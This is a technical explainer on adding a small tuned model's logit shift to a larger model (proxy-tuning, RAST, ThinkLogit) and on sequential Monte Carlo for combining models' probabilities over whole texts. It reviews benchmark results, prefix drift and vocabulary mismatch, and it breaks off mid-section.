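On trivia, the 70B model with the shift almost matched the tuned 70B model. On maths, it closed about half the gap between the tuned 7B and 70B models. A trivia answer is only a few tokens long, so a mismatch between the two models' shifts can do little harm. A worked maths solution, by contrast, involves many choices, and how good each one is depends on how well the model can follow it through.

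Small details of format transferred reliably. The maths examples had four hash signs before the final answer, and so did more than 99.7% of the combined models' answers.

### One reinforcement-learning recipe at several sizes

Ouyang and colleagues hypothesized that reinforcement learning shifts predictions similarly in models of all sizes. They tested this on Qwen2.5 models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from their untuned versions. Their method, RAST, uses the same formula as proxy-tuning.

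The next table shows the share of the gap between the untuned and trained target that the shift closed, averaged over six maths tests. The first row is calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Source of the shift | 7B target | 14B target | 32B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B pair | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B pair | | 84% | 63% |
| 14B pair | | | 85% |

Transfer weakens as the difference in size grows. The 1.5B pair is at a further disadvantage because its reinforcement learning used a different prompt from the one in these tests.

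The gains over the small trained models are smaller. The 14B model trained by reinforcement learning averages 53.5% over the six tests. Adding its shift to the 32B model gives 56.2%, and the 32B model with its own reinforcement learning reaches 58.8%. The combination therefore closes about half of the gap between the two trained models. With the 7B pair, it closes about a third.

To see how much the training had changed, Ouyang and colleagues fed 50 solutions written by a trained model to the untuned model of the same size, one token at a time. The untuned model's most likely token matched the next token in the solution 96.0% of the time at 7B, 95.6% at 14B and 95.2% at 32B. Many of the mismatches were at words that start a check or a change of approach.

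This is evidence that reinforcement learning changes few tokens at any size, but not that it changes the same tokens in the same way at different sizes. A more direct test is whether applying a small model's shift makes the large untuned model agree more often with the large trained one. At 32B, it raised agreement from 95.2% to 96.4%, removing about a quarter of the disagreements. About 36 tokens would still differ in a 1,000-token solution. A combination can therefore solve many of the same problems as the trained model without reproducing its text.

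The method also helped in another model family, Llama 3.1, where a shift from the 8B model raised the 70B model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on grade-school maths, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. Ouyang and colleagues note that the small model's training included problems from both sources, which may have made these two gains larger than those on the other tests.

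### Retraining on code

The code experiment by Liu and colleagues involves a much larger change, because CodeLlama-7B-Python is Llama 2 7B after two further stages of training. The scores below are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

| Model | Writing functions | Data-science problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 |
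| 13B plus shift | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B plus shift | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The shift nearly doubled the 13B model's score for writing functions, but the 7B code model alone still scored higher. Even the 70B combination beat the 7B code model on only one of the two tests, by 1.8 points.

Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the sum as the 7B code model plus the difference between the untuned 13B and 7B models. They hypothesise that general training at a larger scale doesn't help once a model has specialised in a domain.

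The last row for each size shows that a larger model is much better at code if its developer trains it on code, so size still matters in this domain. However, the difference between two general models is a poor estimate of the difference between two code models. The exactness condition requires the gap between the sizes to stay the same, and the code training changed it.

The transfer can work on code. Ouyang and colleagues took the shift from a 7B model trained in programming with reinforcement learning and applied it to a 14B Qwen2.5 model, whose average over three coding tests rose from 62.1% to 66.5%. They give no score for the 7B model alone, so we can't tell whether the combination also outperforms the small model.

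### ThinkLogit and long reasoning

ThinkLogit attempts a harder transfer. It aims to elicit reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens, and includes checks and changes of approach, from a model that writes short solutions. The target is the untuned Qwen2.5-32B, and the small tuned model, which Zhang and colleagues call the guide, is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

The guide and the target differ in training as well as size. The guide had extra mathematical training and was trained on about 800,000 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, while the target had neither kind of training.

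Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and averaged the results. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems per year, and AMC is an easier competition that serves as a qualifier for it. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 23 | MATH, hardest level | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
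|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, 1.5B | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| Target, 32B | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| ThinkLogit | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| 32B tuned on 1,000 examples | 32.9 | 25.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 51.9 | 58.0 |
| 32B tuned on 800,000 examples | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

ThinkLogit scored higher than both of its components on every test. On average, it closed 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (last row), which was trained on the same kind of data as the guide. That is far less than the 88% for chat tuning. Tuning a 32B model on only 1,000 examples also gave better results than ThinkLogit on all six tests.

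The combination's improvement over the guide on AIME 2025 is negligible. With eight answers per problem on 30 problems, the guide got 45 of 240 right and the combination got 46.

Longer answers alone don't explain the gains over the target. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues forced the target to continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its AIME 2025 answers grew from 1,103 tokens to about 8,000, but its score fell from 8.3% to 7.1%. ThinkLogit's answers were shorter, averaging 5,977 tokens.

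These long answers are slow to generate. The target produces 10.1 tokens per second alone and 7.6 with the two small models running one after the other. At these speeds, an average AIME 2025 answer takes 13 minutes instead of two, though any model that reasons at length would need most of that extra time. Speculative decoding can shorten the wait. Mitchell and colleagues let the small tuned model draft tokens for the combination to check, which sped up a Llama 2 combination by nearly 2.5 times without changing its output.

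### Does ThinkLogit beat its guide?

Whether ThinkLogit outperforms its guide on the two AIME exams depends on which measurement of the guide is used. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the same 1.5B model scored 22.9% on AIME 2024 and 21.6% on AIME 2025, under the same limit of 8,192 tokens. ThinkLogit's scores of 22.5% and 19.2% are no better.

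The two papers' scores for the guide on AIME 2024 differ by more than six points, perhaps because of different prompts or sampling settings. Better settings might have improved ThinkLogit too, so this comparison doesn't show whether ThinkLogit outperforms its guide. But its 6.3-point gain over the guide is no larger than the uncertainty about the guide's score.

The token limit complicates the comparison further. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which starts from the same 1.5B model, more than 75% of answers to AIME problems exceed 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. An 8,192-token limit cuts off many of the guide's answers. ThinkLogit's answers are shorter, so part of its advantage may come from finishing within the limit.

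The science and programming results are more convincing. ThinkLogit beats the target, which is the stronger of the two components on these tasks, by 4.9 points in science and 5.8 in programming. It beats the guide by 13 and 18 points, and a change of prompt is unlikely to close those gaps.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a 7B guide, which raised the target to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC 23. They present this as evidence that ThinkLogit benefits from better guides, but they don't report the 7B guide's scores on its own.

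When allowed longer answers, the 7B guide alone does better than the combination. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports that it scores 43.3% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AMC 23, with answers averaging 11,800 and 6,600 tokens. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports an average answer length above 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024 for this series of models.

A limit of 8,192 tokens would lower the guide's scores by an unknown amount. For the combination to outscore the guide, the limit would have to remove about one in six of the guide's correct answers on AIME 2024 and one in eight on AMC 23. Losses of that size are possible given the answer lengths. The scores are also rough, since they correspond to 13 correct answers out of 30 and 32 out of 40. The published results therefore don't show that the 32B target adds anything to a 7B guide. Someone who can allow longer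 answers would probably get better results by running the guide alone.

Guides trained by reinforcement learning gave smaller gains. One, trained on a single example, scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 and raised the target's score from 14.6% to 17.5%. But in the first version of the paper, a closely related guide left the target's AMC 23 score unchanged at 57.2%. Another test used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasons at length, as the target. A guide trained by reinforcement learning after the 1.5B model's imitation training raised the target's score from 45.8% to 47.5%, or four more correct answers out of 240.

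### Guides from another developer

In these experiments, each model's partner came from the same family. Zhang and colleagues also used the 1.5B Qwen guide with three targets from other developers: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct. They matched the vocabularies by pairing tokens with similar spellings. All three targets improved on MATH500, and EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 points.

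These targets had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the small untuned model that the program subtracts, so they differ from it in training stage as well as model family. The shift still helped, which suggests that behaviors such as checking a result don't depend closely on the target's training.

The size of the gains is harder to interpret. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* reports that the guide alone scores 77.2% on MATH500, so a weak target can improve greatly when combined with the guide and still score no higher than the guide alone.

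Liu and colleagues had tried a more distant pairing with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021. They wanted to use Llama 2 7B to update it on recent events. They could see only five log-probabilities per step and could not make GPT-3.5 continue a partial answer, so they used multiple-choice news questions, which are answered with a single letter, and adjusted only the scores for A, B, C and D.

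The small tuned model was Llama 2 7B, trained on ten news articles retrieved for each question. Training raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting shift in logits to GPT-3.5 raised the larger model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers out of nearly 3,500.

Both small models were much weaker than GPT-3.5, but the difference between them still contained useful information. The set-up was favourable, though, because the articles were chosen to match the test questions. It also avoided the main difficulty of longer answers, because the combined models generated only one token.

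### Prefix drift

At each step of a longer answer, all the models take the same prefix as input, including the tokens the combination has already generated. Over many steps, the prefix can become text that none of the models would have produced alone. This prefix drift can make the tuning shift less reliable, because the shift is the difference between two models' predictions, and a model's predictions are most reliable on text like its training data.

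In the comparison of products and averages, for example, model A strongly favoured cat and model B strongly favoured fish. Each gave dog a probability of only 0.099, but their product gave it 0.62. If these predictions stay the same for ten steps, the combination's most likely text is ten dogs in a row, with a probability of about 0.9%. Each model alone would write its own favourite ten times in a row 35% of the time, but would write ten dogs only about once in 11 billion attempts.

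Real models condition on the preceding text, so after an odd prefix they may recover or go further astray. Zhang and colleagues give an example of recovery. On a problem about a polynomial, the guide and the target each worked through the algebra by hand, and answered 100 and 55 respectively. The combination's output began with a Python program, broke off with the word "Wait", criticised the code and started again. It reached the correct answer, 15, and its text resembled neither of the others.

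In other examples, the combination fails. One problem involved a game in which players take one or four tokens from a pile. The combination correctly worked out that a pile of 21 is a winning position, but a few lines later it listed 21 among the losing positions, which broke the regular pattern it had been about to find. It then went back to checking piles one at a time, which was impractical for the 2,024 sizes in the question. In a geometry problem, it derived the same condition in different words for more than 1,000 tokens of output and then guessed.

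The examples show how one bad line in the prefix can affect everything after it, but they don't prove that drift caused the mistakes, because a single model can make such mistakes too.

Longer answers make this worse. Suppose each token has a one in 10,000 chance of an error from which the combination doesn't recover. About 10% of answers would fail at 1,103 tokens, the average length of the target's answers on AIME 2025, and about 45% would fail at ThinkLogit's 5,977 tokens.

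Drift also limits what token-by-token comparisons can show. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement on text written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, so every prefix came from that one model. Two models can agree on 96% of the tokens in such a text and still behave quite differently once the combination generates its own text.

### A weight on the shift

The simplest remedy is to multiply the shift by a strength weight, which gives smooth control in some settings. Liu and colleagues found that raising the weight up to 2.0 made answers to misleading questions steadily more truthful. But the share of informative answers peaked at a weight of 0.4, perhaps because a strong shift leads the model to decline more questions.

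Long reasoning is much more sensitive, according to the first version of the ThinkLogit paper:

| Strength | AIME 2025 | AMC 23 | Tokens per AMC answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target alone) | 8.3 | 57.2 | 835 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| 1.0 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Applying half the shift gave worse results than applying none. If the weight simply moved the model part of the way towards long reasoning, the score at half strength should fall between those of the target and ThinkLogit. A half-strength shift may start lines of reasoning but not sustain them to the end.

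RAST was less sensitive to the weight: on MATH500, accuracy stayed fairly high between 0.3 and 1.5 and peaked at 0.5. Reinforcement learning had changed few of the model's preferred tokens, so scaling the resulting shift probably disturbs the text less than scaling a shift learned from 800,000 examples.

How well the transfer works also depends on when the shift is first added. Zhang and colleagues found that adding it from the first token often led to repetitive text, so they let the target generate the first 100 tokens alone. Without this warm-up, accuracy on AMC 23 fell from 62.2% to 50.9%, below the target's own score, and answers became about 50% longer.

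Another option is to ignore unreliable parts of the shift. Mitchell and colleagues tested their cut-off, which leaves tokens unscaled if the small tuned model gives them low probability. With Llama 2, keeping tokens that covered 95% of the probability reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt. At 90% and 80%, errors rose to about 0.35, so the benefit is doubtful.

### Weights that change at each step

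A constant weight gives every token the same guidance, although some need more than others. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculate a new weight at each step. They assume that tuning would move the large model's distribution as far as it moved the small one's, measured by KL divergence, and look for the weight that makes the two distances equal. With several small models tuned for different tasks, the method gives each its own weight.

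In their tests, shifts from 7B models closed 96.4% of the gap between an untuned and a fully tuned 13B model on single tasks, and 86.3% when one combination had to handle several tasks. These figures are high, but the two models are close in size, and in the chat experiments by Liu and colleagues, the 7B model alone closed about 87% of the gap at 13B.

In the cat, dog and fish example from the previous section, tuning moved the small model by 0.105 nats, and the rule sets the weight to 0.95 so that the large model moves by the same amount. The best weight was about 1.26, so the rule weakens a shift that was already too weak. It prevents the large model from moving much further than the small one did, but it doesn't account for cases where the large model needs a bigger change or a change in another direction.

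Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing weights could also help the target break out of loops, by reducing the shift when the text begins to repeat itself. They haven't tested this.

### Training the guide on the target's errors

The ThinkLogit-DPO variant trains the guide further on right and wrong answers from both models. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers from the guide and five from the target for each of several thousand maths problems. This gave about 55,000 pairs, and they trained on 10,000 of them. Pairs in which the target was right train the guide to leave good answers alone, and pairs in which the guide was right train it to steer the target more strongly where the target fails.

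The average score on the six tests rose from 42.5% to 43.5%. The largest gains were 3.2 points on the hardest MATH problems and 2.5 points on AIME 2025. The AIME 2024 score was almost unchanged, and the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the training pairs came from maths.

Zhang and colleagues tested other ways of training the guide on AMC 23, where the original guide gives the combination 62.2%:

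| Further training of the guide | Combination on AMC 23 |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Both kinds of pair | 63.7 |
| The guide's own right and wrong answers | 58.8 |
| Only pairs in which the guide was right | 57.2 |
| Only pairs in which the target was right | 51.9 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's correct answers | 60.9 |
| Imitating the guide's own correct answers | 55.6 |
| Imitating the target's correct answers | 44.7 |

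Only the full mixture improves on the untouched guide, by five correct answers out of 320. The other rows provide stronger evidence because some of the losses are large. Zhang and colleagues report that imitating correct answers from either the guide or the target made the guide better on its own but made the combination worse in both cases. A guide's own accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well its shift will suit a target.

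Training on the target's errors also makes the method less convenient. An ordinary guide can work with any target that has a suitable vocabulary, but a guide trained on one model's mistakes would probably need new answers, new pairs and another round of training for each new target.

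## Does combining next-token predictions combine the models' probabilities for whole texts?

The theory behind adding a small model's tuning to a large one concerns complete answers, but a program that adds logits combines predictions one token at a time. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Multiplying two models' predictions at every step generally doesn't multiply their probabilities for the whole text, even when the models share a vocabulary, because softmax rescales the result each time.

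### What rescaling does

Let $p_k(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ be model *k*'s probability for token number *t* of a text *y*, given the tokens before it. The text-level product multiplies the models' probabilities for complete texts and divides once, by the total over all texts:

$$P_{\text{text}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}.$$

Logit arithmetic computes the token-level product. It divides at every step by a normaliser, the total over the possible next tokens *x*:

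$$Z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_x \prod_k p_k(x \mid y_{<t})^{w_k}.$$

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole text:

$$P_{\text{token}}(y) = \prod_t \frac{\prod_k p_k(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{w_k}}{Z_t(y_{<t})} = \frac{\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}.$$

Both formulas have the same numerator, but *Z* is the same for every text, while the product of the step normalisers depends on the text's prefixes. A text whose prefixes have small normalisers gets too much probability. The two distributions are equal only if the normalisers multiply to the same number for every text.

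When the weights are positive and sum to one, −log $Z_t$ is the smallest mean KL divergence that any combined prediction can have from the models' own predictions, by the earlier proof for the product of models. It is zero when the models' predictions are identical and positive otherwise. A small normaliser therefore means that the predictions differ, and the token-level product favours prefixes after which they do. With weights of 1 and 1, the normaliser is also small when both models spread their probability over many tokens, even if their predictions are identical.

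In this example, each text has two tokens. The first is *a* or *b*, and the second is *c* or *d*. Two models both give *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5 each. After *a*, one model gives *c* and *d* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After *b*, both models give *c* and *d* 0.5 each. Both models have a weight of 1 in the table.

| Text | First model | Second model | Multiplied | Text-level product | Token-level product |
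|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| *ad* | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| *bc* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| *bd* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.368 | 0.25 |

Texts sampled from the token-level product start with *b* 50% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the text-level product. The normaliser for the first token is 0.5 for every text, but the normaliser for the second token is 0.5 after *b* and 0.18 after *a*. Dividing by 0.18 restores the probability that *a* loses in the text-level product because the models disagree about what follows it. If each model has a weight of one half, the text-level product starts with *b* 62.5% of the time, while the token-level product still does so 50% of the time.

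To sample from the text-level product one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each candidate token's score by the total score of all its possible continuations. Those totals are 0.18 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*, which gives *b* its 73.5% probability. Real texts have far too many possible continuations to add up.

The same lack of lookahead affects programs that make a model's output follow a rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits under a rule that exactly one must be a 1. The texts 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of one third. Blocking forbidden digits step by step gives 100 a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, because half of all attempts start with 1 and 100 is the only permitted text that does.

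Averaging next-token probabilities also fails to average the models' probabilities for whole texts. Suppose models A and B from the earlier comparison, which strongly favour *cat* and *fish* respectively, each make the same predictions at two successive steps. Averaging at each step produces *cat* followed by *fish* 20% of the time, but the average of the models' probabilities for that pair is below 0.1%, because neither model is likely to produce it. Multiplying each model's weight at every step by the probability it gave to the text so far corrects the average exactly, but there is no similarly simple correction for products.

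### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues demonstrate the difference with GPT-2. They multiplied its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each one with the token-level and the text-level product. For comparison, they calculated each completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is".

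The text-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the probabilities from the explicit prompt. The token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The token-level product gave too much probability to completions like "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word *a* is a likely next token after both prompts, so it gets a high probability at the first step. After *a*, the probability under each prompt is probably spread over many words, so the normaliser is small, and dividing by it inflates the probability of every text that begins with *a*. After *Carl*, *Sagan* probably has a high probability under both prompts, so the normaliser is larger and the inflation is smaller.

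The two correlations may exaggerate the difference. The 200 completions came from a search that ranked partial texts by their token-level scores, so all of them score fairly well on that measure. A narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. The experiment also covers only one pair of prompts and one small model from 2019.

### How sequential Monte Carlo works

Sequential Monte Carlo is a general method for sampling from distributions whose total is too large to compute. Chan and colleagues use it to approximate the text-level combination. For a product of models, it works like this:

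1. The program starts several empty texts, called particles, and gives each a weight of 1.
2. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
3. It multiplies the particle's weight by the normaliser for that step.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, it resamples. It draws a new set of particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and gives all the new particles the average weight. Promising texts are then likely to appear several times, and poor ones to disappear.
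5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every particle has reached an end token. Each finished text then counts in proportion to its weight.

Step 3 is the correction. The token-level product divides each text's probability by its normalisers, and the weight multiplies them back in.

With ten particles in the example above, about five would start with *a* and five with *b*. After the second token, those starting with *a* each have a weight of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and those starting with *b* each have a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The weights total 1.7, and the *b* particles account for 1.25 of that, or 73.5%. The average weight, 0.17, is an estimate of *Z* and is exact in this example.

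The program decides when to resample by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of the number of particles. In the example it is 8.2 out of 10, so the program would resample at this point if the texts were longer.

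The result approaches the text-level distribution as the number of particles grows, but a small set can miss good texts. A particle's weight drops only after it reaches a prefix where the models disagree, and by then the better alternatives may have no particles left. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, without resampling, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target distribution from the one sampled from.

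### Accuracy and running time

In their main tests, Chan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and combined each model's predictions under two different prompts for the same task. They weighted the two predictions equally and used ten particles and five repetitions. The tasks, with 100 questions each, were sorting words alphabetically, writing database queries, producing JSON documents that fit a given format, solving grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The scores are the weighted percentage of particles with a correct answer.

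| Task | Llama, better prompt | Llama, product | Qwen, better prompt | Qwen, product | Phi-4, better prompt | Phi-4, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 | 41.2 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| Database queries | 36.9 | 41.9 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| JSON documents | 86.1 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Grade-school maths | 73.6 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
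| MMLU | 58.3 | 54.5 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

Chan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on MMLU, but the product's results are more mixed. It beat the better prompt in eight of the 15 cases and lowered Qwen's maths score by 7.6 points. The largest gain was Phi-4's on maths, but its starting scores were so low for a model of that size that the format of its answers was probably part of the problem.

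On MMLU the product did worse than the better prompt for all three models. Chan and colleagues suggest that a product helps most when both prompts are moderately successful on the same question, because it can then concentrate probability on the answers they share. It helps little if one prompt already succeeds or both fail. Their plots of individual questions fit this explanation.

An earlier version of the paper directly compares text-level sampling with ordinary logit arithmetic, which also multiplies the predictions. Outperforming a single prompt doesn't show that text-level sampling is the better of the two. The table gives accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

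| Task and model | Token-level product | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama | 43.2 ± 6.0 | 40.9 ± 0.7 |
| Word sorting, Phi-4 | 27.2 ± 5.1 | 27.6 ± 1.2 |
| Database queries, Llama | 43.6 ± 3.4 | 41.7 ± 1.7 |
| Database queries, Qwen | 49.4 ± 2.9 | 50.9 ± 1.1 |
| JSON documents, Phi-4 | 87.2 ± 4.4 | 86.4 ± 1.0 |

Neither method is clearly better. In the latest version, Phi-4 scores 26.2 on word sorting with the token-level product and 28.5 with sequential Monte Carlo, but those intervals overlap too. Runs that approximated the text-level product more closely tended to be more accurate, which is indirect evidence in its favour. The same tendency held for minimums but not for averages. On these tasks, though, most of the benefit seems to come from multiplying the predictions, whether token by token or over whole texts.

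Sequential Monte Carlo is also slower. These are the average times in seconds to produce one JSON document:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-level combination | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Running a model under two prompts should roughly double the time, but the token-level combination multiplies it by six or eight, so much of that time is probably due to the software. Using ten particles takes a little over twice as long as the token-level combination. Models with different vocabularies need a version that works on bytes instead of tokens, and this version took between 76 and 155 seconds. None of these tests involved models trained to reason at length, whose answers can take thousands of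 steps, over which the particles' weights could become uneven.

### The case for combining token by token

Researchers who combine models token by token generally know that this only approximates combining their probabilities for whole texts. Mitchell and colleagues define emulated fine-tuning with a formula for complete answers, then replace its single normalizing sum, which they call intractable, with a separate sum at each token. Their results show that the approximation is useful, but not how much accuracy it loses, because some of the error may arise from the small model's tuning suiting the large model poorly.

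Decoding-time realignment removes that second source of error by using a tuned and an untuned model of the same size. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from a model tuned with a penalty β for moving away from its starting point. They add its logits, weighted by λ, to the untuned model's logits, weighted by 1 − λ. This weighting gives exactly the model that ideal tuning with a penalty of β/λ would produce when it is applied to whole texts, but only approximates that model when applied token by token. They tested the approximation by retraining models with the new penalties.

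In the first test, a small summarisation model earned a reward for summaries of a set length. The combined and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. In the second test, a larger model summarised Reddit posts, and Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The combined and retrained models again gave similar results for λ from 0.5 to 10, including values above 1, which extrapolate beyond the tuned model. In other examples, strong extrapolation garbled the text. For instance, a 7-billion-parameter chat model ran words together with λ at 10.

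These tests compare average scores, which can agree even when the distributions over texts differ. In the earlier maths problem, the large model chose algebra half the time before tuning and 60% of the time after ideal tuning, which removed every wrong answer. Doubling the strength of that tuning should change nothing, because the remaining answers are all correct and equally rewarded. The text-level product stays at 60%, as it should. The token-level product squares the ratios at the first token, 1.2 for algebra and 0.8 for trial and error, which raises algebra's share to 69%.

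The approximation is safest when the normalisers hardly vary. Vieira and colleagues removed invalid token sequences from a model's distribution in two ways. One method blocked invalid tokens and rescaled at each step, and the other rescaled once over complete texts. Invalid tokens usually have so little probability that each step's normaliser is close to 1. On one collection of texts, the small GPT-2 model originally needed 201.0 bits per text (lower is better), compared with 200.7 after token-level rescaling and 199.1 after text-level rescaling. On another collection, the token-level method did better for all but one of the models.

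The token-level combination also has the advantage of always being defined. Chan and colleagues define the text-level one only where the total *Z* is finite, and with a negative weight it may be infinite. Suppose that at every step the target and the small tuned model continue the text with probability 0.9, and the small untuned model with probability 0.5. Each extra token then multiplies the combined score by 0.9 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.62, so scores grow with length and the total is infinite. A length limit makes the total finite, but the longest texts then have most of the probability. The token-level combination continues with a probability of about 0.99 at each step.

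Researchers can also train a single model to imitate the combination, which avoids running two models for every answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) does this by minimising the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and those of the combination at each prefix. Because the training target is the token-level combination, the new model also learns that combination's errors.

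### Reward or advantage?

Working token by token also has a theoretical defence. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities is an advantage, which takes into account the future as well as the reward for the next token. Choosing tokens by it is therefore less short-sighted than choosing them by that reward alone. The advantage $A$ of a token is its own reward plus the change it makes to the value of the prefix, as in the earlier formula for the log-ratio.

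For a single model, this fully justifies the token-level method. Multiplying the untuned model's probabilities by $e^{A/\beta}$ gives the tuned model's probabilities, which already sum to one, so every normaliser is 1 and the token-level and text-level products are identical.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example that fits this reading. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole summaries, then changed a correct summary of a post about a job interview so that an offer of 38,000 became 250,000 and an entry-level position became a management one. The log-ratios changed most at the wrong words and little elsewhere, although the training had never marked individual words. This is one of a handful of examples, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

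They then apply the same reading to emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, where the log-ratio comes from a small model and the predictions it adjusts come from a large one. The combination multiplies the large model's probabilities by the exponential of the *small* model's advantage. For this to equal ideal tuning of the large model, three assumptions have to hold:

- The small model's tuning must be optimal for the reward that the large model is meant to pursue, including at prefixes that the small model would rarely write itself.
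- At each prefix, the gap between the large and small models' values must be the same whichever token comes next, the condition that the maths problem breaks.
- The penalty β must be the same, with a strength weight of 1. Values depend on β, so multiplying an advantage by 2 doesn't give the advantage for a doubled reward.

The second assumption is not needed at the text level. Rafailov and colleagues use the known result that adding $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each token leaves the best tuned model unchanged. Here *s* and *s′* are the prefixes before and after the token, and Φ is any function of a prefix. The small model's advantage is the original reward plus a term of this kind, with the small model's values as Φ. Over a complete text, these values cancel except for a constant that depends only on the prompt. The small model's log-ratio is therefore a correct *reward* for the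 large model, which is how it is used when summed over whole texts. It can still be the wrong *advantage*, which is how it is used when probabilities are rescaled at every step.

In the maths problem, ideal tuning multiplies the small model's probability for every correct answer by 4, whichever method the answer uses, and reduces the probability of every wrong answer to zero. Applying these ratios to the large model's complete answers gives algebra 60% of the time, the same as tuning the large model itself, whereas applying them token by token gives algebra 20% of the time.

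Sequential Monte Carlo would correct this. The normaliser after the first token is 9 for algebra and 1.5 for trial and error, so weighting their shares of 20% and 80% by the normalisers gives 60% and 40%. But the correction relies on the small model's ratios being right over the whole answer. In an answer of several thousand tokens, small errors in the ratios could add up to a large error in the weights. Chan and colleagues tested combinations of prompts and of tuned models, but not tuning shifts.

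## What goes wrong when two models have different vocabularies?

Almost every combination so far has used models with the same vocabulary. Many attractive pairs don't share one, since the best small reasoning model and the best large model may come from different developers. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to combine models, describes different vocabularies as a substantial obstacle to averaging predictions. Different vocabularies cause three separate failures, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

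### Token numbers that stand for different strings

Even the letter A has different token IDs in Qwen3.8 and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, so adding their logits position by position combines scores for unrelated tokens. Qwen's vocabulary is also longer, which leaves about 48,000 of its tokens with no MiniMax logit to add. If a program cuts the longer list to fit, the code runs without an error and softmax produces meaningless probabilities.

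Two models can give the same string different token IDs. Matching tokens by their text instead of their ID solves this for every string that is in both vocabularies. It doesn't help with strings that are a single token in only one vocabulary.

### One token against several

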